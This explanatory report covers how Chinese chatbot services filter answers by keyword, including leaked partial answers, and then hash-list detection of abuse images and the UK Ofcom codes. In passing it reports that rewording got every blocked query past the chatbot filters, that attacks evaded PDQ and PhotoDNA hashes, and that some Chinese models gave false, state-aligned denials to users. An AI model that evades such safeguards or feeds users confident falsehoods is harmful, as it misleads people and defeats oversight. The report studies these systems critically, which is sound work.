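On DeepSeek and Qwen, the part of a blocked answer that reached the browser was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Kimi's blocked answers were shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer to the browser, but the web page hid most of it.

Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen about mass surveillance in China and show the response in their conference slides. The server first sent links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. It then sent a paragraph about state monitoring that mentioned the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang and stopped partway through a sentence about security cameras. An error code followed, and the page replaced everything with a content warning, although the user's computer had already received almost all of the text.

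A service can avoid showing prohibited text by holding back its output until it has been checked, as AWS does in its default streaming mode. The delay depends on how the service checks. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service checks them in batches of 100, taking half a second per batch. A prohibited word at the start of a batch could stay on the screen for two and a half seconds if sent unchecked, and holding the batch back would make the user wait that long for the first words.

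Checking an answer against a plain list of terms requires much less delay. If no entry is longer than ten characters, a service only has to hold back the latest nine characters to keep every entry from reaching the user. Combinations of words are harder to block, because the second word may come several paragraphs after the first. The near-complete answers suggest that the services checked in large batches, matched combinations or ran a slower check as well as a word list, but the traffic doesn't show which.

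The researchers attribute the leaks to the pressure of global competition, which seems plausible, since users notice a slow chatbot more than they notice hidden text. The leaks are legally awkward, though, because the Interim Measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop transmitting it, and in these cases the provider had already transmitted most of it.

Web search also leaked information when a service blocked after the search, because it had already sent the list of results. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per query. Seven of the 33 domains that appeared most often in the five services' results are inaccessible in mainland China, including those of Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

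Search may also increase the number of blocks by bringing prohibited terms into the answer. Excluding blocked prompts, DeepSeek answered 22% of the time after a search and 88% without one. Kimi answered 67% of the time after a search and 91% without one, but Qwen answered more often after searching. The questions that led to a search may also have differed from those that didn't, because the services searched automatically for only some of them.

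### The evidence for keyword matching

The servers' responses didn't show which rule had caused a block. To find out, the researchers extracted names and other sensitive terms from each blocked prompt, then submitted them separately and in every combination. Every prompt that a service had blocked at the input stage, or that Baidu-Chat had blocked before searching, contained at least one combination that triggered the filter even without the rest of the question.

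The differences between languages also suggest word lists. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same prompts in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. A check based on meaning should treat translations of a question similarly. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, yet usually answered both in Chinese. This is hard to explain as policy, but could easily happen if different people maintain the English and Chinese lists.

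Neither result rules out a classifier, since a trained model could also give a bare name a high score. The prompt and answer filters probably share some entries. In 36% of the queries the researchers adapted to test the answer filters, at least one sensitive term also triggered a prompt filter.

Four of the services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. The phrase is a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, so someone had added it to the filters. People can't anticipate every variant, and rewording got every blocked query in the study past the input and output filters.

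### What is known about the libraries

The companies don't publish their lists, but one of them, the security company Qihoo 360, described its filter publicly when it launched its chatbot Zhinao in June 2023. Yu writes in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that a Chinese service probably has two layers: a model trained to follow the official line and a keyword filter. A sensitive word in the user's input or the model's output forces the user to restart the conversation.

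*ChatGPT Like ChatBot Zhinao Knows What & What Not to Say* (Basheer, 2023) adds that human moderators continually updated 360's list, with oversight by the public security department. If that is right, the police had some influence over the entries, although Article 10 gives them no such role. Basheer's account of the product launch is second-hand and does not describe how the oversight worked.

Lists from older services give an idea of scale. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 distinct censorship rules on eight search platforms accessible in China, including Baidu, Douyin and Microsoft's Bing. The Wire China describes a leaked list of over 35,000 banned search terms about Xi Jinping alone, including homonyms of his name and pairings of it with negative words. The national standard suggests at least 10,000 keywords for all subjects together, so an established internet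 company would have had little trouble reaching that minimum.

In March 2025, it emerged that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found a different kind of library, a collection of articles on an unsecured server. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. China Media Project's *China’s AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small part of the data. Each article came with an instruction telling a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories, producing a label that other software could read.

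The three highest-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current political affairs. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over livelihoods. The only specific example in the scheme was Taiwan's political situation. Other categories, such as sport and culture, were harmless, so a label recorded an article's subject and not whether it was illegal. The boundaries were also loose, and reports of officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two categories.

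The dataset shows that somebody in China was using a language model to label politically sensitive material in bulk. A provider could build a library of labelled examples in the same way, but nothing in the published analysis connects the data to a chatbot's filter. The instruction's stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for local governments and companies. Some coverage treated the dataset as a censorship machine, on limited evidence. China Media Project linked the server to Baidu but could not confirm that Baidu had produced the data.

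Such a library has a particular weakness in China. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which a state that suppresses dissent more thoroughly leaves fewer examples for training a classifier. Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that social media platforms still rely on people to make the final decision in ambiguous cases. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so people probably spend their time adding entries and reviewing logs rather than ruling on individual answers.

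On the first day of a scandal there are no labelled examples of it, but a service can add a keyword to its filter immediately. In August 2025, after police beat protesters in the city of Jiangyou, China Media Project tried the phrase "Jiangyou police" on several chatbots. Kimi-K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 refused at once. DeepSeek began an answer about the protests and then removed all of it. When asked about police beating people there, Baidu's Ernie instantly displayed what looked like a prepared text, which called the claim inaccurate because police protect the public. Doubao gave information about the bullying case behind the protests and suggested talking about something else.

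The models had probably finished training before the protests, so the refusals most likely came from something the companies could change within days, such as a keyword list. Ernie's reply also suggests that an entry on such a list can trigger a prepared answer instead of a block. When the entry is wrong or the prepared answer is false, this is worse than a block for the user, who may mistake a confident denial for fact.

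### Refusals learned in training

The second layer in Yu's account, the model's own training, works less predictably, so a company with a legal duty to block certain content can't rely on it. Ablove and colleagues counted 57 short refusals written by the models themselves in about 6,000 chats. DeepSeek wrote 36 of them, compared with 230 external blocks. No query produced such a refusal in every run, and the queries that produced any did so in an average of three runs out of five. When asked in simplified Chinese why the former foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, Qwen answered in one run that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. It acknowledged the dismissal in the other four runs.

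In a larger study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

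Pan and Xu tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models arose because the Chinese models were weaker or had learned from censored Chinese text. They compared English with Chinese prompts and found that the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, and there the gap shrank considerably. Poor technology would have affected those questions too. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the difference, since they had no experiment that could isolate its effect. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least, but its academic origins could also explain that.

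A false answer can be harder to notice than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, while the other Chinese models were closer to the 6% to 10% range of the American models. Some of these errors may result from a lack of information rather than censorship.

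Pan and Xu's figures don't separate the effects of training from those of filtering. They used the companies' programming interfaces, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese providers can filter there too. The same paper cites better evidence of training. Models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 pick up its evasions, which a keyword list on DeepSeek's servers could not cause.

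Counts of refusals may also become less informative, because a study that counts only blocks and refusals would score answers that follow the government's position as uncensored. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen in 2025 with over 100 prompts. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that followed the government's position, and Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs baseless. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar move from refusal to reframing in models that take pictures as well as text.

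### Ordinary questions and later versions

The researchers chose their 80 questions to provoke the filters, so a figure such as 186 of 240 doesn't measure how often Baidu-Chat blocks ordinary users. Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured that. Pan and Xu found by chance that DeepSeek refused an ordinary request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

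Measuring the false positive rate would take a much larger set of innocent questions. If a filter blocked none of 80 such questions, its true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a single block. The companies could easily do this from their own logs.

The team ran its main tests from the United States. In February 2025, it also tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same blocking methods and similar consistency in blocking prompts. It did not test from mainland China, where providers might apply different rules.

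All five services changed during 2025, and the researchers warn that the leaks may not last. Baidu-Chat, for example, began to offer DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek still had the timing problem later that year. When Reporters Without Borders asked it to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, and the whole list vanished as the model began to write "Liu".

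## Hash lists of known child sexual abuse images

Providers in many countries recognise images of child sexual abuse using shared lists compiled by outside organisations, whereas each of the Chinese companies keeps its own secret list of words. Two of the most important shared lists come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. NCMEC also runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report suspected child exploitation. The lists contain hashes rather than pictures, so a company can recognise a known image without holding a copy of it.

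The method works because offenders share the same files repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 48% were unique, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

### From a picture to 256 bits

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook (now Meta) developed, is the easiest to explain because the company published the code. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) acknowledges a large debt to an older public method called pHash. PDQ works in four steps:

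1. The software discards the colours, smooths the picture and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine detail. The software keeps 256 numbers (16 by 16) that give the strength of the broader patterns.
3. It finds the median of those numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.
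4. It adds a quality score, which is low for pictures too uniform to produce a useful hash.

The distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of their 256 positions.

Sources give slightly different thresholds for a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, reports that PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match. The documentation of an independent version, pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), gives 31 or less. The two rules almost always give the same result. Splitting the numbers at their median gives a normal picture's hash 128 ones and 128 zeros, so between two such hashes,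 every change from 1 to 0 must be balanced by a change from 0 to 1. The distance is therefore even and can't be 31.

### What a higher threshold catches

For *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 Flickr photographs in seven ways and compared each copy with its original. They give distances as shares of the hash, and the table shows these distances in bits.

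| Change to the picture | Average distance, of 256 bits |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Reduction to a small Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Watermark in one corner | 26 |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 |
| Black border | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |
| A different photograph | 128 |

With a threshold of 31, PDQ catches nearly all compressed or enlarged copies of an image but misses most cropped ones. It does not match mirrored copies to the original.

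Dalins and colleagues obtained similar results with 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. Converting a file to another format left 99.96% of the copies within 30 bits of the original. Adding a large opaque logo and cropping less than 5% of the picture each pushed just over half of the copies beyond that limit. A service can also hash flipped and rotated versions of each upload, but the researchers found that it would then need a threshold near 60, with slower searches and more false positives.

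A threshold of about 84 bits would catch about half of the cropped copies in McKeown and Buchanan's test. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), 1% of innocent images matched at a threshold equivalent to 83 bits. At that rate, a service that receives a million innocent images a day would get 10,000 false matches a day.

The number of wrong matches also depends on the length of the list, because the software compares each upload with every entry. If q is the chance that an innocent picture matches any one entry and N is the number of entries, then

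chance of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − q)^N,

assuming the comparisons are independent. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, write that a service with millions of entries needs q to be one in ten million or lower. It may need to be much lower. NCMEC shares more than 12.1 million hashes. If all of them were perceptual hashes of images, a q of one in ten million would give an innocent picture a 70% chance of matching something. Keeping that chance to 0.01% would require a q of about 8 in a trillion.

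PDQ would easily meet this standard if the bits in its hashes were random, because the chance of two random hashes being within 31 bits of each other is around 1 in 10^37. Hashes of real photographs are not random, and among the roughly 50 million pairs of different photographs that McKeown and Buchanan compared, the closest pair differed in only 10 bits. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so those two photographs may have shown the same scene.

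Some kinds of picture are particularly prone to wrong matches. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large set of training images, used pHash to look for duplicates and found that pHash grouped unrelated pictures of horizontal stripes and confused small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee, a bird and a coffee mug. PDQ's longer hash and quality score should reduce such errors, but the hash still records mostly the broad layout. An innocent picture that matches once will match every time somebody uploads it, so the errors repeatedly affect the same people.

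### Exact hashes and PhotoDNA

The lists also include cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, which find only exact copies but practically never match by accident. They are quick to compute. In the Australian test, MD5 took no more than 0.02 seconds for 90% of the files, while PDQ took about 0.08. A service can check for an exact match first and use a perceptual hash on files that don't match.

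PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, is the standard tool in this field. Microsoft licenses it free to police and child-protection bodies but has not published a full description of how it works. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests because they could not readily obtain it. Its error rates are therefore much harder for outsiders to check than PDQ's.

The organisations keep their lists secret because anyone can run PDQ at home and alter an image until it no longer matches. Secrecy offers only limited protection. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that evaded both PDQ and PhotoDNA, and others that altered an image until its hash matched a chosen target. Researchers have also reconstructed recognisable pictures from the hashes of both systems, which is another good reason not to publish the lists.

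### How an image enters the lists

The IWF has 17 analysts who search for abuse images and respond to reports from the public, and 14 assessors who grade what the analysts find, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. The assessors use English sentencing categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal and sadism, B covers other sexual activity, and C covers any other indecent image of a child. Assessors also record the apparent age and sex of the children. The system then creates a hash automatically.

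The number of people who must agree on each image seems to have changed. The IWF's annual report for 2021 said that three trained experts had assessed every image on the list, while its current description of the service says that at least two people assess each one independently. A separate team of five, under a different director, checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency.

In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a British police database. If the 14 assessors had done all the work themselves, each would have viewed nearly 200 items per working day, even if only one person looked at each item. A significant proportion of the police material did not qualify, because it fell below the legal threshold or the assessors could not be certain that it showed a child.

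NCMEC works under US federal law, which covers depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving anyone under 18. Its analysts label each file with its content type and an estimated age range. They review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. NCMEC does not state whether three different people do these reviews. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were using the list. NCMEC shares it voluntarily, while UK rules require some services to use hash matching.

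An image can be illegal in one country and legal in another. The IWF therefore adds information to each hash about how the image relates to the laws of several countries, according to the IWF's *Creating IntelliGrade*. Companies can receive the IWF list through a cloud service that uses PhotoDNA to compare their users' files with the list automatically.

Neither NCMEC's annual report nor the IWF's account of its methods describes how anyone can have a wrong entry removed. Several reviews before entry make mistakes less likely, but they also make any remaining mistake hard to find. A company receives only the hash, so it can't tell that the original picture is innocent. The same wrong entry can affect users of dozens of companies until someone looks at a matching file, recognises the error and tells NCMEC or the IWF.

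The IWF may soon broaden what a hash list entry means. In October 2025 it began to grade some lawful images as "exploitative", and assessors had placed more than 72,000 in this category by the end of the year. They include borderline sexualised pictures, lawful pictures of known victims and images whose subject is probably but not certainly a child. The category was for internal use, but the IWF intends to share it with companies, arguing that this could protect victims and allow earlier intervention. But a match would no longer mean that the file was illegal. A company that used both kinds of entry would have to keep them separate, or it could report people for lawful photographs.

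### Apple's abandoned design

In 2021 Apple announced a system for checking customers' photographs that had extra protections against such mistakes, but it later abandoned the plan. The system would have used an entry only if it appeared on lists from child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions. A government that forced one organisation to add a political image, for example, could not have made the system search for it. The drawback was that the rule also excluded every genuine abuse image known to only one organisation, which made the list shorter.

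Apple also required several matches in an account before a person reviewed it, which can greatly reduce false alarms. If an innocent photograph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching and a customer has 10,000 photographs, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 9.5%, but the chance of five or more is about 1 in 13 million. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but someone who takes twenty nearly identical photographs of the same object could get twenty wrong matches at once.

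The system compared images using NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash produced by a trained model, and counted only identical hashes as matches. McKeown and Buchanan found no two different photographs with the same NeuralHash in their tests, and the closest pair differed in 5 bits. However, only 49% of heavily compressed copies and 1.2% of cropped copies kept the original's exact hash. The system would have missed most altered copies, though someone with hundreds of known images could still have reached the required number of matches.

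Researchers extracted the NeuralHash model from an iPhone, and attackers could then use it to make harmless pictures match chosen hashes. Requiring several matches offers little protection, because an attacker can send a victim several such pictures. A human reviewer would probably notice that the pictures are harmless.

### What AI companies match and report

An AI service can hash every picture that a user uploads and compare it with the lists before the model processes it. If the picture matches, the service can block the request and send the match to a person for confirmation. People also verify matches in Amazon's photo-storage service, Amazon Photos. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, according to Amazon's transparency report.

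Uploads account for most of the AI-related misconduct by users that companies report. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of these about its training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the rest as follows.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
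| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse images | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | over 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what | over 133,000 |

The first two rows make up about 96% of the 182,000 reports in the first three. The reports partly reflect what the companies can detect, since hash matching makes known uploads easier to find than newly generated images, so 96% may overstate the share of misuse that starts with an upload. The figures do not show how many reports began with a hash match.

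Companies' labels do not reliably identify AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but companies had marked just over 11,000.

The totals for individual companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI sent about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee published *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting* in June 2026.

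A high number of reports can result from more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting, and it does not measure their quality. More than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable at first because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The company later resubmitted them with more detail. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, sent 2,838 reports in 2025, and none contained a usable location.

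### Images that have no hash yet

*CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child-exploitation cases, says a basic limit of PhotoDNA and similar systems is that they cannot detect new images. An image generator given the same prompt twice normally produces two pictures with different layouts and therefore different hashes, so listing the hash of one doesn't help to find the other.

A hash check on outputs still has some use. If a user uploads a listed image and asks for a small change, the result may keep enough of the original layout to match. But if the user starts from an ordinary photograph of a child, neither the upload nor the result is on a list, so a classifier has to judge the picture. Unlike an exact hash, a classifier can wrongly flag a new image, such as a parent's innocent photograph, as abuse.

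AI-generated images can be added to the list once someone finds them. UK law treats photorealistic ones as "pseudo-photographs", which fall under the same legislation as real photographs. Separate legislation covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. The IWF assesses and then hashes an AI-generated image as it would any other, and records in the hash data that AI made it. Companies can then recognise copies of that image.

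The IWF found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, including images of children under two, though the increase may partly reflect where analysts searched. People must assess each image before it can join the list, and in that time a user can generate hundreds of variations. An entry is therefore most useful for an image that offenders share widely, and does nothing to stop one that a user generates once and keeps.

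### Amazon's million reports

Amazon used a hash list to scan billions of publicly available items in its AI training data for known abuse images. It removed any matches and reported them to NCMEC. Reports from its AI division rose from 30,759 in 2024 to 1,098,047 in 2025.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported the reason for the increase in a story The Star also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson said the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

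In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley in April, Amazon (2026) wrote that people had since reviewed the detections and found 99.60% of them to be false. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 abuse images, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The precision was therefore about 0.4%.

The check may not have had an unusually high false positive rate. If "billions" means at least two billion items, the check wrongly matched at most about 0.055% of the innocent ones. But at most about two items in a million were confirmed abuse images, so even a small error rate produced 250 false reports for each correct one. In its letter, Amazon does not name the hash it used or give the threshold.

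A wide threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because deleting a million innocent pictures from a collection of billions does a developer little harm, while a missed abuse image could stay in the training set. But when a developer reports matches, someone else has to deal with the mistakes. Amazon could have used the wide threshold for deletion and had people check the matches before reporting them. At ten seconds per picture, checking all 1.1 million would have taken about 3,000 hours.

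None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained information that police could act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, that Amazon had left out even the matching file and its hash. NCMEC's analysts therefore could not spot the false positives, and learned about them only in January 2026. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon argued that scanning training data could not provide the same detail as its consumer services. It later reviewed the detections, however, and found web addresses for some of the confirmed images.

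The reports also misled the public. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Companies used that box for AI-generated images, uploads to AI tools and known images in training data, among other things. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports in six months under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned an AI-generated image. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon for sending unexplained reports and NCMEC for a form that did not distinguish between these cases.

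Amazon changed its procedure after Grassley's inquiry. People now confirm detections from the public web before the company reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, which summarises an August 2026 letter from NCMEC. The summary also says the reports include the file, its name and the address where Amazon found it.

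## The UK code on hash matching for intimate images and terrorist content

Amazon chose its own threshold and reported the matches before anyone had checked them. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, has published rules on setting thresholds, checking matches and the quality of the hash list in its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. The codes describe how social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and similar services can meet their duty to protect users from illegal content.

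The codes are recommendations. The *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) that DSIT, the UK's technology department, prepared for Parliament sets out their legal effect. A provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied with the duty, but it may do something different if it can show that it still meets the duty. Departing from a code does not by itself make a provider liable, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account, so most providers have good reason to follow it.

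### Conditions for a list of child abuse images

The most detailed conditions are in measure ICU C9, on child abuse images. In the consolidated draft that Ofcom prepared in 2026, the measure applies to services at high risk of carrying such images if they have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or exist to store and share files. It also applies to large services at medium risk. These services should use perceptual hashes to check what users post publicly, and their hashes should come from at least one supplier with expertise in identifying the material. The supplier should have arrangements to:

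- "secure (so far as possible)" that an image is correctly identified before its hash enters the database;
- avoid plain discrimination on grounds such as race or sex when identifying images;
- update the database regularly;
- review suspected mistakes and remove the hash where appropriate;
- protect the database from unauthorised access, interference or exploitation, including by its own staff.

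The provider should regularly obtain the latest version of the hash list, because a correction at the source has no effect on a service that still uses an old copy. The list should reflect the full range of images that are illegal in the UK, including indecent ones that show no sexual activity. Providers can add hashes of images that their own moderators have found, but they need their own process for checking and correcting those entries.

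China's standard for keyword libraries gives figures for size and updating but no test of whether an entry is right. Ofcom's conditions have almost the opposite emphasis. They address accuracy but set no minimum size or update interval, so a supplier that updated its list every three months could perhaps argue that it did so "regularly". The condition on removal is particularly useful because wrong entries are hard to detect from a hash.

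The removal condition still has a gap, because ICU C9 does not expressly require a company that uses the list to tell the supplier if one of its moderators finds a wrong entry.

Another measure, ICU C10, covers lists of web addresses where child abuse images appear. Suppliers should regularly review these lists and remove any address that no longer qualifies. This extra condition makes sense because the content at an address can change, while a hash always describes the same file.

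### Choosing the threshold

Ofcom gives no maximum distance between two hashes. The technology should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", and providers should take four things into account:

- the risk on the service and any available information about how common the images are there;
- the proportion of matches that are false positives;
- how well the provider's other systems find those false positives;
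- the importance of keeping false positives out of reports to the National Crime Agency or foreign agencies.

A single number would suit some services badly because precision depends heavily on how common the listed images are. For example, a threshold might catch 90% of listed images and wrongly match 1 in 100,000 innocent ones. Its precision would be 99% on a file-sharing site where 1 upload in 1,000 is a listed image, but about 8% on a family photo service where 1 in a million is.

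The provider should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose the settings. The measure covers content on a service, so it does not apply to Amazon's scan of its training data, but the second and fourth factors describe Amazon's mistake quite well.

### Intimate images and consent

On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided to extend hash matching to intimate images shared without consent. The full text of the new measure, ICU C14, is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on the decision, the aim is for providers to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading third-party database.

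SWGfL, a British charity, runs StopNCII, which lets people who fear that someone will share an intimate picture of them create a hash of it on their own phone or computer. David Wright, the charity's chief executive, said in a news release from Ofcom (2026) that the picture never leaves the person's possession and that the tool also works for AI-generated deepfakes. Victims therefore do not have to send the picture to strangers, but nobody at the database can check what the hash represents.

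The code defines the prohibited content by reference to the offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images, which depend on consent, so even a person looking at the picture cannot always tell whether it is prohibited. An adult performer may sell a photograph on one site while a former partner posts it elsewhere without permission, and both copies have the same hash.

The Act requires providers to have "reasonable grounds to infer" that content amounts to an offence, not proof to a criminal standard (Ofcom, 2026). They make that judgement from the relevant information reasonably available to them. An entry in StopNCII can supply some of that information. It is good evidence that the person in the picture did not consent to its circulation if that person created the hash, but it may be no evidence if someone else did.

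Ofcom deals with the difficulty by allowing two types of entry in the database. A hash is "verified" if somebody had determined that the content was intimate image abuse by the time the hash was added, and "unverified" otherwise. The measure therefore accepts entries that would fail the conditions for child abuse images.

| Matter | Child abuse images (ICU C9) | Intimate images (ICU C14) |
|---|---|---|
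| Source of the entries | At least one supplier with relevant expertise | No expertise condition |
| Check before entry | Correct identification, as far as possible | None for unverified hashes |
| Size of the list | No number; must reflect the range of illegal material | Hashes of "a significant number" of original items |
| Updating | Regular | "Proactively", with "reasonable regularity" |
| Wrong entries | The supplier reviews suspected mistakes | The provider takes reasonable steps to have the hash removed |
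| Review of the threshold | At least every six months | At least every six months |

ICU C14 also permits cryptographic hashes for videos if the database does not support perceptual video matching. This is a considerable weakness because cryptographic hashes miss edited copies.

### How the code handles wrong entries

An unverified hash can enter the database without anyone checking it, so the main check comes when it first matches something. The provider should treat that match only as a reason to suspect the content and review it. For later matches, the provider may continue to review the content or, if it has enough confidence in the technology, remove it immediately.

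This works well against some mistakes. For example, if somebody enters a hash of a politician's official portrait, the first match leads to a review, the reviewer sees an ordinary photograph, and the provider should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the database. Removing it would also protect users of other companies once those companies update their copies. ICU C14 therefore fills the gap in the child abuse measure, at least on the provider's side. The code does not directly bind the organisation that runs the database, so "reasonable steps" may mean only asking it to remove the hash.

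The check is much weaker against a malicious entry for a picture that really is intimate. A competitor or stalker could hash the performer's photograph and submit the hash while posing as the performer. The reviewer would see an intimate image that matches a database of non-consensual images, and would probably remove it. That decision would make the wrong entry look more reliable, and the provider could then remove further copies without anyone looking at them.

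The performer can complain under the code's measures on complaints and appeals, which it lists among the safeguards for ICU C14. If the provider comes to believe the performer's account, it should also seek removal of the hash, even if it has never seen the original picture. But by then the performer has already lost access to the content, and perhaps some income. Verifying the identity of everyone who enters a hash in a database could reduce the risk, although many victims would be reluctant to give their names.

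A reviewer may also wrongly blame the database entry for a false match. A perceptual hash can match an innocent photograph that resembles the listed one, in which case the entry is correct and the threshold caused the error. If providers removed the entry after every such match, they would gradually delete the hashes of genuine victims' images. Ofcom therefore allows a provider to infer from the matching picture that the entry is wrong only if the provider reasonably believes the two hashes are exactly the same. With PDQ, that would mean a distance of 0 rather than, for example, 24.

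The rule on first matches applies to each configuration of the technology, so if a provider raises the threshold from 20 to 31, the first match with each unverified hash at the new threshold also needs a review. This is sensible because an entry that produced only correct matches at 20 may produce wrong ones at 31.

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal. According to DSIT, support was broad, but some warned that unverified hashes could lead providers to detect content that is not intimate image abuse. Requiring verification would avoid much of this, but it would burden victims, because somebody would have to see each picture before its hash could protect anyone. Ofcom's choice not to require it therefore seems reasonable, though it depends on how carefully companies carry out the first review and handle complaints.

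Victims raise a different objection, that a person can only hash a picture they have or at least know about. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a survivor named Zoe says that the measure does not cover women who suffered a drug-facilitated rape and later wonder whether pictures exist. Many of them search the internet for evidence of their own abuse. Ofcom says victims need to report an image only once, which helps those who have found one. The code helps the others somewhat, because a provider that discovers an unlisted image should take reasonable steps to add its hash to every database it uses.

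### How many matches people should review

Both measures call for human review of "an appropriate proportion" of matches, so a person does not have to look at every one. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) explains how to choose that proportion for ICU C14 but does not give a percentage. Ofcom adopted the final guidance on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review for intimate image*.

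The draft calls for more review in some circumstances, such as when the threshold is set to favour recall or the hashes are unverified. Providers should also consider how a mistake would affect the user, including loss of access to the service or of income from advertising and subscriptions, and how quickly they could reverse it. But review can delay removal while the image continues to spread. If a provider has strong evidence that its matches are accurate, it may be appropriate to review fewer of them.

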